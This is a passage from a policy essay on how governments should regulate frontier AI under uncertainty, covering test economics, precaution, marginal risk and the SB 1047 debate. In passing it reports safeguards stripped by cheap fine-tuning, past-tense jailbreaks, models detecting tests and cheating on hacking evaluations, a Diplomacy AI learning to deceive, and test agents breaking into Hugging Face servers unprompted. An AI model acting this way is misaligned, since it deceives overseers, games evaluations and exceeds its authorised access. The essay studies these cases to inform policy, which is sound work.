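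The test is valuable even though it does not make any model safer by itself. Banning only the models it flags prevents an average of $7.2 billion in expected losses per model and costs an average of $2.1 billion. The government could therefore pay up to about $5 billion per test and still do better than if it permitted every model.

Most of these bans would be false alarms, with more than 12 safe models banned for every dangerous one. The policy is still worthwhile because a missed danger does so much more harm than a ban. A government could reduce false alarms by running a second test before banning a model. If the two tests' errors are independent, a model that fails both has about a 39% chance of being dangerous. In practice, two tests for similar signs will often make the same mistakes, so the second would add less.

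Information is worth gathering only if it could change a decision. If the initial probability is below about 0.28%, even a positive result doesn't raise it enough to make the ban worthwhile. If it is above about 9.3%, the ban is worthwhile even after a negative result. The test is useful between those figures, and a more accurate test is useful over a wider range. For example, a test that detected 95% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 1% of safe ones could change the decision at any initial probability between about 0.02% and 31%.

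### Permission, prohibition and waiting

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, reaches a similar three-way division using signal detection theory, a method for telling a real signal from noise. In this model, a regulator intervenes when a score summarising the scientific evidence about a technology is above a chosen cut-off. Harmful technologies tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, so raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more dangers.

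The best cut-off minimises the expected cost of both mistakes. At that point, the evidence is K times as likely to come from a harmful technology as from a harmless one, where

K = (probability of harmless / probability of harmful) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed danger).

Each cost is how much more the wrong choice costs than the right one. In the invented example, the odds are 99 to 1 that the model is harmless, and a false alarm costs $20 billion. A missed danger costs $880 billion more than a ban would have, even after counting the ban's own $20 billion cost and the $100 billion of expected loss that remains. K is therefore 99 × 20/880, or 2.25. A positive result on the first test is eight times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. Since eight is greater than K, the result is strong enough to justify the ban.

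If K is very small, almost any evidence would justify intervening, so the regulator might as well prohibit the technology now, which Kaivanto calls a red light. If K is very large, almost no evidence could justify intervening, so the regulator should allow the technology (a green light). In between, the evidence could justify either decision, and the best policy is to wait and monitor (an amber light).

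The size of the amber range depends on how well scientists can tell harmful technologies from harmless ones. Kaivanto measures this by dividing the gap between the two groups' average scores by the spread of scores within each group. If one technology is picked at random from each group, the harmful one has the higher score 76% of the time when this ratio is 1, but only 56% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, when it is 0.2.

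With a K of 2.25 and the better evidence, the regulator would intervene against about 38% of harmful technologies and 10% of harmless ones. With the worse evidence, it would intervene against fewer than one in 10,000 of either, effectively permitting everything. If the initial probability of danger were 5% instead of 1%, it would prohibit nearly everything on the same poor evidence. Two officials who start from 1% and 5% would then reach opposite conclusions, and they would be unlikely to see any evidence that made them agree. Kaivanto expects much the same polarisation when the public stops trusting science.

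The model does not treat waiting as a separate option with its own benefits and drawbacks. An amber light means that evidence could change the decision, but that evidence may arrive too late or cost too much to be worth waiting for.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Waiting is most valuable when one of the choices is irreversible. Kaivanto recounts a 1974 analysis by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher of whether to develop a wilderness. A government that leaves the land alone this year can still build on it next year, but once it builds, it cannot get the wilderness back. If the government expects to learn more about the land's value, leaving the land alone is worth something extra because it keeps both choices open. The same reasoning applies to releasing a model's weights to the public, which is also irreversible.

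*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, a new technology improves faster than the old one and can spread to every sector, but it might turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes the technology look a little safer. Society does best to adopt it slowly, starting in the sectors where it could do the least damage, and to speed up later. Private firms adopt it too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

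In one illustration, the initial probability of disaster is 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Half of the sectors that use the technology cannot switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because the model assumes that more capable technology does more damage. Acemoglu and Lensman caution that there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the numbers used in the model.

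People in this model learn only by waiting to see whether a disaster happens. After 20 years without one, the probability of danger has fallen from 20% to about 8%. If the hypothetical test described earlier could detect the same danger, a single negative result would lower the probability from 20% to about 5%, which would take 30 years of waiting. So a government may do better to pay for information than to wait.

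Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objected that people may learn nothing by waiting. In Gans's model, people can discover harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

Suppose that full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 26% chance that it is harmful and also does damage of 4 in each period. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. On average, full use loses 0.04 in the first period, but it reveals whether the technology is harmful. If people can then stop, they have a 74% chance of gaining 1 in the second period, and the average gain over both periods is about 0.63. If they cannot stop, full use loses about 0.08 on average over the two periods. Using the technology in half of its possible applications would still gain about 0.12,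 because people might notice the harm in time to keep it out of the other half.

The lesson is to adopt a technology quickly if people can reverse the decision, and to experiment on a smaller scale if they cannot. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for products such as medicines, but doubts that they can show how a technology changes behaviour over time. For example, a laboratory test could not easily show whether several years of using AI tutors makes students lazier or more curious.

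Gans was mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. Learning by using is a much worse idea if the first clear sign of danger might be a catastrophe. In a later paper, Gans finds that rules applied after harm, particularly liability, work better than advance restrictions in many scenarios, but few companies could pay for a $1 trillion loss.

Monitoring could be useful in both models. If people can discover dangers in a laboratory, a duty to test will uncover more of them. If dangers appear only in use, somebody has to record the incidents and notice what they have in common. In Gans's model the warning comes without any monitoring, but in real life thousands of people could have the same problem and not know about each other.

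Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combined the two kinds of learning. They considered a regulator who knows less than the company and does not know how much the company cares about harm to others. They proved that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can scale up the technology in each period and changes as evidence comes in. Society is no worse off if the company stays below the cap, because its caution leaves room to respond to bad news. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reached a related result for a fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on experiments, used together.

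An adaptive limit depends on monitoring, since the regulator needs evidence to adjust the limit and must check whether the company obeys it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and how to enforce it. They also assume that the company and the regulator start with the same estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful, but people disagree about that likelihood in AI.

They now think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems have since taught people a lot without causing significant harm. This record is some evidence of safety, but only weak evidence against a rare disaster. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's figures, three years without a disaster would lower the probability from 20% to about 18%.

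### The price of delay

Waiting also does harm if the danger grows in the meantime. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that AI failures could spread through connected systems, much like a disease through a population. They write that in such cases the costs of delay are "often multiplicative", while the costs of acting early are "often linear and additive".

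Suppose a fault in widely used trading software has done $1 billion of damage, and the total doubles every week. After four weeks it will have reached $16 billion. If an emergency safeguard costs $100 million a week, starting it four weeks earlier costs only $400 million more. Kolt and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes act on interim results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, instead of waiting for a full study.

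Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the argument depends on the harm spreading quickly. Epidemiologists can measure how fast a disease is doubling, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI failures in general. The losses from early action can compound too. If a rule keeps out a technology that would have raised economic growth, the loss grows every year. The argument is most convincing for fast incident reporting and for giving officials the power to respond quickly, since both are useful even if it is unclear which failures will spread.

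Delay also has to achieve something. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that must keep its monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without falling too far behind schedule. In one scenario, which uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take at least 17 months at 2.9 months per halving. The company has 30 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the company could not meet both requirements.

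Nobody has measured r, the amount of danger that a month of safety research removes. Officials therefore could not calculate the threshold for a pause even if they knew the probability of a catastrophe and the loss it would cause.

### Precaution and innovation

In political debates, people are more likely to appeal to a principle than to do these calculations. The best known is the precautionary principle, which has more than twenty definitions. The philosopher Neil Manson suggested in 2002 that such principles specify a kind of damage, a level of evidence and a remedy. The versions that Kaivanto discusses differ in all three.

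| Version | Damage | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible | Short of full scientific certainty | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Any harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |
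| Friends of the Earth testimony to the US Senate (2002) | Significant harm to health or the environment | Nature or likelihood of the harm uncertain | Prevent the activity until science shows that the harm will not occur |

The Rio version is compatible with the break-even formula because it calls for cost-effective measures. It rules out one excuse for doing nothing but does not specify how much evidence is enough. The 2002 version sets a standard that no new technology could meet.

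The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including the precautions. A ban on advanced AI might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also prevent the discovery of a drug that would save millions of people. Nobody can prove that the ban wouldn't do such harm, so the principle forbids the ban as well as the AI. The principle seems to give clear advice only to people who consider just one of the two dangers. The objection also applies to monitoring, because a government database of dangerous test results could leak.

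In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower version, borrowing conditions from John Rawls. People should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome if they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gaining more than that option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. The threats must also be realistic. This version avoids Sunstein's objection because it applies to few decisions. A ban on advanced AI probably does not qualify, since many people care a lot about what AI might achieve, especially those with diseases that nobody can yet treat. Monitoring gives up much less, but it does not guarantee an acceptable outcome, so Gardiner's principle does not directly support it.

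Druzin, Boute and Ramsden go further than most supporters of precaution. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), they argue that the precautionary principle is already a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges governments to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They acknowledge that scientists disagree about how likely this is. Even if this duty exists, a government would still have to decide whether monitoring was enough to fulfil it.

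Some opponents of precaution favour an innovation principle, which the European Regulation and Innovation Forum, an industry group, has promoted since 2013. Under it, EU institutions should fully assess and address the effect of any proposed rule on innovation. Kaivanto argues that this is compatible with the Rio version of precaution if it means counting the benefits that a rule would prevent. The two principles conflict when supporters of either refuse to weigh the value they favour against others. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, comes close to doing this when it urges policymakers to reject the precautionary principle entirely and not let speculative concerns hold back AI.

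The proactionary principle, which the philosopher Max More proposed in 2004, gives high priority to the freedom to innovate. Under this principle, people should also count opportunities lost through restrictions as fully as direct harms, and keep measures in proportion to the probability and size of the effects. The proportionality requirement is close to the break-even formula.

Monitoring causes less conflict between these principles than restriction does. A company that has to register a model and report its test results can keep developing it, so even someone who thinks innovation should be allowed by default could accept the requirement. If the company has to wait for an official to approve the report, the requirement is a restriction and the principles conflict again.

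### Very small probabilities

The formula gives strange results if the loss is large enough. Suppose the disaster is human extinction. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, without counting future generations. The $50 million monitoring programme would then be worth its cost if the probability of extinction were at least about 1 in 320 million, and the $20 billion ban if it were at least about 1 in 3.6 million. Nobody can tell whether the risk from a new technology is above or below probabilities this small, so the formula would justify almost any measure that might help.

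One response is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, which philosophers call the *de minimis* principle. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which such men did not worry about. But small risks add up, as with the drinks of chlorinated water in the Benzene case. If each of 1,000 models has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster, a regulator who considers them one at a time would ignore them all, although together they carry a risk of about 1%. Kaivanto objects that any sensible cut-off must also depend on the costs of error and the quality of the evidence.

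A better response is to consider the tiny probabilities on the other side. A ban on AI might also cause extinction, if a pandemic came that could be stopped only with AI's help. Without specific evidence for either possibility, there is no reason to give one more weight. This is a good reason to disregard an unspecified possibility, as courts do with purely hypothetical risks, but not a small risk that is supported by evidence.

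Monitoring can be justified without the extinction argument. For a loss of $1 trillion, the hypothetical programme is worth its cost at a probability of 1 in 4,000. That is above Buffon's cut-off, so someone who ignores probabilities below the cut-off could still support the programme.

### When nobody can defend a probability

Estimates of the danger from AI differ so much that a government may be unable to defend any of them. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a survey in which the median expert put the existential risk at about 10%, while Gan's scenario uses the AI Futures Project's figure of 75% for development at full speed. *The Economics of p(doom)* treats 1% as a low estimate. Unlike an insurer's estimate of house fires, none of these figures is based on a record of past cases.

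The break-even formula is still useful because it requires only a judgement about whether the probability of harm is above or below a threshold. People who estimate that probability at 0.1%, 1% and 10% differ by up to a factor of 100, but all of them should support the hypothetical monitoring programme. Only those who estimate it at 10% should support an immediate ban.

Another approach is to choose the option with the least regret, meaning how much worse an option is than the best one available for a given probability. Suppose a government is willing to consider any probability from 0.1% to 10%. It can do nothing, ban the model now, or spend $50 million on the first test and ban the model only if the result is positive. The expected losses, in billions of dollars, are as follows.

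| Option | Loss at 0.1% | Loss at 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 1.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 |
| Ban now | 20.1 | 30.0 | 19.1 |
| Test, and ban if positive | 2.3 | 31.5 | 1.5 |

Testing first is never much worse than the best option, though other options are better at both ends of the probability range. The government can therefore test first without deciding how likely the harm is.

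A government still has to defend the range of probabilities it considers. If that range extends above about 19%, an immediate ban has the smallest worst-case regret, because the test misses a fifth of dangerous models. Someone who believes the 75% figure could reasonably reject monitoring as too weak, at least if a ban cost only $20 billion. If a ban cost more, testing first would be attractive over a wider range of probabilities.

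A regulator may be unsure of both the probability of harm and the losses from a wrong decision. Kaivanto supports regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product under supervision for a limited time and on a limited scale, because the regulator can learn about these losses while they are still small. But Kaivanto doubts that sandboxes would work for general-purpose models. These models have so many uses that a regulator could not list them all, let alone estimate the losses from wrongly allowing or forbidding each one.

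A regulator could more easily estimate the cost of a reporting rule and ask what officials would do with the reports. The rule might be worth its cost even at a low probability of disaster if a bad test result would lead officials to order a fix or delay a release. Monitoring that would not change what anyone did would not be worth its cost, however likely the disaster.

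## Why is it hard to say what the potential risks of general-purpose AI are?

A government can't estimate how likely a disaster is, or how much harm it would do, until someone has said what the disaster would be. For most products this is the easy part. Regulators begin with what people use the product for, who comes into contact with it and how it could hurt them.

The EPA did this for 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a liquid that factories use to make other chemicals. It published a 119-page document setting out the chemical's hazards, its uses, the ways people and wildlife might encounter it and the groups that might be exposed. It then looked for studies, and the gaps it found were specific enough for somebody to fill. According to Judge Henderson's opinion in *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the agency found data on long-term exposure for mammals and plants,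 but none for birds or for soil invertebrates such as earthworms.

A regulator has much less information to start from when assessing a general-purpose model. Its developer can list some intended uses, but not all the uses that customers will find. It could harm many people who have never used it, such as the victims of scams written with it. Developers know some of the ways it can fail, such as stating falsehoods confidently, but they keep discovering others.

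### Uses nobody planned

Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to work with language, and people later found that it could play chess well (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*). *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) describes an AI system that learned to deceive its human opponents while training to play the strategy game Diplomacy. Its makers had not expected this. Testers see only the abilities they look for, so a model may have others that nobody has noticed.

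Assessors can avoid part of this problem through threat modelling, which starts from the harm. They choose an outcome they want to prevent, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, and work out what an attacker would need and how much of it the model could supply. Bengio and colleagues report that Meta and Anthropic both use this method. It makes the assessment manageable, but it covers only the harms that someone has thought of.

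### Abilities that change after training

People can also change what a model does after its developer has tested it, and it may not cost them much. Arbel and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers at MIT asked a Meta model how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training to remove its safeguards, and it gave them step-by-step advice. Training the original model had cost an estimated $5 million. (Instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge.)

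Well-meant changes to a model can also have side effects. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers retrained models to sound warm. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored similarly to more reliable models on standard tests.

Customers can connect a model to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and let it work through a problem in many steps. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that what such a system can do depends on the surrounding software and the computing power used to run it, as well as on the model.

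The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured the effect of that computing power. Testers usually limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model can process during a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised this limit on seven sets of tasks. They used 12 models, though not every model on every set. The models could submit several answers, and they summarised their earlier work when they ran out of room. Each model tried each of its tasks five times under each set of conditions. On five of the seven sets, the models were tested both with and without being told whether each answer was right. The average gains varied widely across those five sets.

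| Tasks | Usual token limit (approximate upper end) | Raised limit | Average gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
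| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The other two sets were hacking exercises. Ten models tried 71 short hacking puzzles, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses such results to estimate the longest task a model has at least an 80% chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For the best models at the time, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14. About 8% of the hacking tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model could finish The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

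A regulator who saw only the 2-hour figure would have badly underestimated these models. That error would have been easy to make because, according to AISI, a larger budget rarely changed the results until recently. Earlier models lost track of the task or failed to recover from mistakes, so a low budget had little effect on their results.

The result applies more to some dangers than to others. In the hacking exercises, the models were told when they had succeeded, and AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work. Hackers can often do this because they can see whether they have got in, but someone trying to change public opinion may never find out what worked.

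Even in computer security, the gains from more time and money can shrink. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, on flaws in real software. It found diminishing returns as the time limit rose from 30 to 90 minutes and the spending limit from $1 to $10 per task. The budget still affected which model looked most capable. Claude Opus 4.5, which cost more per token than its rivals, did poorly on small budgets but could get the best results on larger ones.

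### What a good test result leaves open

A single success shows that a model has an ability, but no number of failures can show that it doesn't. Suppose that testers make a dangerous request 300 times and the model refuses every time. A model that complies 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 300 times. To be equally sure that the model complies less than once in 10,000 requests, the testers would need about 30,000 refusals in a row.

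A reassuring test result applies only to requests like the ones the testers made. Bengio and colleagues report that people have bypassed safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Models can also often detect that they are being tested, which makes a reassuring result less convincing.

Test results can also exaggerate the danger. AISI found that models cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, and a model that gets the answer through a loophole has not shown that it could break into a computer system.

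Testing is still worth doing, but the earlier calculation of its value assumed that a test caught 80% of dangerous models. Nobody knows what share a real test would catch. To measure it, testers would need models they already knew were dangerous in the relevant way. They could deliberately train some models to misbehave, but those might be easier to catch than a model that became dangerous by accident.

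### From a software flaw to a real attack

The same ability can be dangerous in one setting and nearly harmless in another. In its *Appendix: Monitoring Template*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, illustrates this with a model that helps someone make a weapon. The suggested response to the same model depends on how much expertise a person needs to use it for this purpose and where they can get the materials. If it takes a master's degree and the materials come only from heavily regulated suppliers, the template suggests doing nothing. If a local shop sells the materials, the options include restricting the model or the materials. The NTIA offers these responses only as an example of how officials might reason.

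The ability to find software flaws is a good example because the evidence for the early steps toward harm is strong. For this ability to cause serious harm, roughly the following has to happen.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A model breaks into practice systems | Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks | Known |
| A model finds flaws in real software | Agents did this in *CyberGym-E2E* | Known |
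| A hostile person or group gets a capable enough model | Attackers already use AI, but nobody knows how many could use it at this level | Partly known |
| The target has a flaw that it has not fixed | This varies from one target to another | Assumed |
| The defenders fail to stop the attack | A practice system can't show how a particular company would respond | Assumed |
| The attack does serious damage | This depends on what the attacker reaches and how quickly the victim recovers | Assumed |

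The agents in *CyberGym-E2E* did about as well on flaws made public after their training data ended as on older ones, so they probably weren't just remembering the answers. AISI found in 2026 that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as the closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. A developer that keeps its model away from criminals may therefore delay their access to similar abilities by only a few months, though defenders can use that time to fix flaws.

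The size of the risk depends heavily on the assumed steps. If each of the last three has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all three happen is about 73%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 13%. More tests of the model would not help much in choosing between these figures. A government would learn more by finding out how quickly hospitals and power companies install security updates.

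Defenders can use AI too, but it may not help both sides equally. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), spending more on agents raised their scores on a test of attack but did not meaningfully raise them on a test of defence. The defensive test covered the work of security teams that investigate intrusions, but not finding and fixing flaws before anyone exploits them, which requires much the same skill as attacking.

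### How much danger does a model add?

Some of this danger would exist without the model, since criminals were breaking into computers long before they had AI. The danger that a model adds beyond existing models and other tools is called its marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues report that some companies use marginal risk to state how much risk they will accept. A researcher might measure it by comparing what novices can do with the model to what they can do with only a search engine.

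Marginal risk is a sensible measure for deciding whether to release a model. It stops people from blaming a chatbot for information that is in any library. But the result depends on what the evaluator compares the model with. Suppose the chance of a serious attack on a power company is 2% a year, and each new model raises it by half a percentage point. Each of ten developers could truthfully say that its model was only slightly more dangerous than the one before, but after the tenth release the chance would be 7%.

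A government could avoid this by comparing every model with the tools available in a fixed year, such as 2022. The tenth developer would have some grounds to complain that most of the increase came from its rivals. For a decision about one release, it is fairer to compare the model with the tools already available at the time. For monitoring, the total matters more, because the government needs to know that the risk has reached 7% even if no single company is responsible.

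### Monitoring to find a reason for monitoring

Developers hold much of the evidence that a government would need to identify the risks. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading companies have internal models more capable than any they sell, and that training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent researchers can't build their own to check the results. This makes the popular argument for monitoring circular, because it requires someone to identify a risk before the government starts monitoring, when the government may need to monitor to find the risk.

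The 1976 chemicals law created a similar problem, because the EPA needed grounds for suspicion before it could order tests. In a court brief, the Environmental Defense Fund and the National Wildlife Federation (2023) argue that under this system the agency rarely had adequate or timely information to regulate toxic chemicals.

Congress relaxed this condition in 2016, but the EPA still has to justify its orders. In the *Vinyl Institute* case, the D.C. Circuit threw out an order to feed 1,1,2-trichloroethane to quail because the EPA had relied partly on evidence it hadn't made public. The agency had to explain publicly why it needed the information, though it didn't have to show that the chemical was dangerous to birds.

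For AI, one way out of the circle is a light duty to disclose. All large developers would have to report their test results and safety plans, whether or not anyone had found a danger in their models. Evidence about frontier models in general would justify the duty, and the cost would be low if the companies had already done the tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that improving public knowledge of the risks is arguably the main task of frontier AI regulation for now. As they point out, if the duty depended on finding a danger, developers would have an incentive not to look for one.

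*AI Regulation*, a paper from Stanford, raises several problems with this approach. A law may demand information that nobody can collect, agencies may lack the expertise to check what they receive, and the criteria for registering a model may not match its risk. A simpler problem is that a company can report only the tests it has done. Under AISI's old token limit, an honest report would have contained the 2-hour figure.

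The law could require developers to follow the advice of McFadyen and colleagues and show how a model's score changes as its computing budget grows. That would have revealed the problem, but it would also have made the duty heavier, because someone has to pay for the longer tests. A light duty gives the government some information at low cost, and that information may justify asking for more. But if the first reports are reassuring, officials won't know whether the models are safe or the tests were too easy. They would need at least a few independent tests to tell.

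Governments can also get some evidence without compelling anyone, which makes the problem less circular. Anthropic, for example, gave AISI access to Mythos Preview. The evidence that models can find software flaws was available without a general duty to disclose. Compulsion matters more for what outsiders can't see, such as a model that a company uses only internally or declines to share.

### The technology or its applications?

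Because a model's uses are hard to list, some people would rather regulate the uses than the model. A rule for AI in lending can specify the people at risk (applicants) and the failure (unfair refusals), which makes an ordinary risk assessment possible again. Supporters also say this approach leaves developers free to experiment.

Arbel and colleagues want governments to regulate AI as a technology, including how companies design, train and test it. They argue that officials could never cover every later use of a general-purpose model, and that a model is hard to contain after release. They also think that reviewing the technology as a whole could catch harms that nobody predicted. This last argument is weaker than it sounds, because officials who review a model for unknown harms have no obvious basis for approving or rejecting it. They can make the developer search more widely, but at some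 point they have to decide that the developer has searched enough.

Ball and Ramakrishnan find faults in both approaches. If a model has learned in training to deceive people, a customer has little chance of detecting this, so it would make no sense to make the customer responsible for preventing it. Rules for uses can also apply very broadly. A Texas bill under consideration until March 2025 covered AI that had a material effect on people's access to jobs and services. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, an employer might have needed to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

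But examining one model at a time can also miss dangers. A developer might have a model that is very good at planning but contains no information about dangerous viruses, and a weaker model that does. The two together could be more dangerous than either alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore focus on the companies that build the most powerful models and everything those companies do, including how they protect their secrets and vet their staff.

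An article in Lawfare argues for regulating the development, deployment and use of AI together, as governments do in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aeroplane design before it enters service, and other rules cover pilots, maintenance and passengers. The comparison is helpful, but inspectors know what a safe aeroplane has to do because it has a specific purpose, which general-purpose AI lacks.

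The choice of whom to monitor can depend on who can see the problem. A developer can measure whether its model is good at hacking, but a bank that uses the model usually can't. The bank can see whether it is refusing loans to one group of applicants more often than another, which the developer may never find out. Asking each only about what it can observe is less work than asking both about everything.

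### Does "potential risk" exclude anything?

A frontier model can help with so many activities that anyone can describe how it might contribute to almost any crime. Mill complained that officials with preventive powers can argue that almost any free act makes some crime easier, and his complaint applies especially strongly to frontier models. If a plausible story were enough to establish potential risk, every general-purpose model and every public library would pose a potential risk of nearly every kind of harm.

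But a potential risk, as defined earlier, needs specific evidence or reasoning. Someone who alleges one should be able to name the ability, the people who might misuse it (or how the model might fail without misuse) and the steps that lead to harm. They should have evidence for at least some of those steps, and a reason to think the model adds to the danger. The software-flaw case meets this standard even though its last three steps are assumptions.

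Kolt's examples show that models can have unexpected abilities, which is a reason to look for more of them. They don't show that the next one found will be catastrophic, or that a model must have some terrible ability that nobody has found. A prediction that the next model will be better at hacking, by contrast, follows a measured trend.

Inconclusive tests are harder to classify. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because, as Bengio and colleagues report, their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In the Benzene case, OSHA was not allowed to treat the lack of a proven safe dose as evidence of danger. A company's failure to rule out a risk is similarly weak evidence if its test was too crude to settle the question. The failure is much stronger evidence if the model got most of the necessary steps right and the testers were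 unsure only about the rest. A regulator would have to see the results to distinguish between these cases.

Even with this stricter meaning, the term "potential risk" rules out particular accounts of how harm could happen more often than it rules out models. A frontier model qualifies if there is one well-supported way it could cause serious harm, and hacking is already one. The models excluded would mostly be less capable ones, such as a small chatbot that can do only what free software has done for years without serious harm.

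## How strong must the evidence of AI risk be before governments act?

Nearly every frontier model poses at least one potential risk, so a government can't use that label to decide how forcefully to respond. It also has to decide how much evidence it needs before using each of its powers. This is difficult because AI models change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Their report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it leaves open which mistake is worse.

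Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, the same report said that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a whole cyberattack by itself in the real world. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. A legislator still relying on the best summary available in February would then have been wrong about this.

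### The case for a high bar

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should be free by default to try out new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He thinks governments that plan around hypothetical worst cases will prevent many of the best outcomes. He would deal with most problems after they appear, through means such as lawsuits and consumer protection law.

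That works for ordinary products, but lawsuits can't repair a disaster that bankrupts the company responsible or leaves nobody to sue.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also oppose drastic early action, but mainly because they expect AI to change society slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise them first. If AI follows the same course, institutions will have time to notice harms and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, for instance through better computer security, than restrict who can build powerful models. In an earlier book, *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they dismissed attempts to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to check the estimates against.

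People have taken up AI faster than they took up personal computers, according to Bengio and colleagues, and at least 700 million were using the leading systems every week by early 2026. But Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly concerned with changes like reorganising a hospital around a chatbot, which is harder than just using one. More seriously, some dangers don't depend on wide adoption. A group of hackers can do a lot of damage with a model that few other people use, and a developer was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face when they did so.

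*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects and criticises several other calls for more evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood what risks AI adds beyond those of other computer systems. In a letter about SB 1047, a California bill, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress complained that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The bill became the best-known test of the argument that governments should wait for more evidence.

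SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The bill would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

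However, Newsom's veto was about more than proof of harm. His main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them, when smaller specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also accepted in his veto message that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

The bill combined monitoring, safe practices and a restriction on release. A governor who thought the evidence justified monitoring but not the restriction on release still had to sign or veto the whole bill. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose safety information but leaves out the restriction on release.

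### Who produces the evidence?

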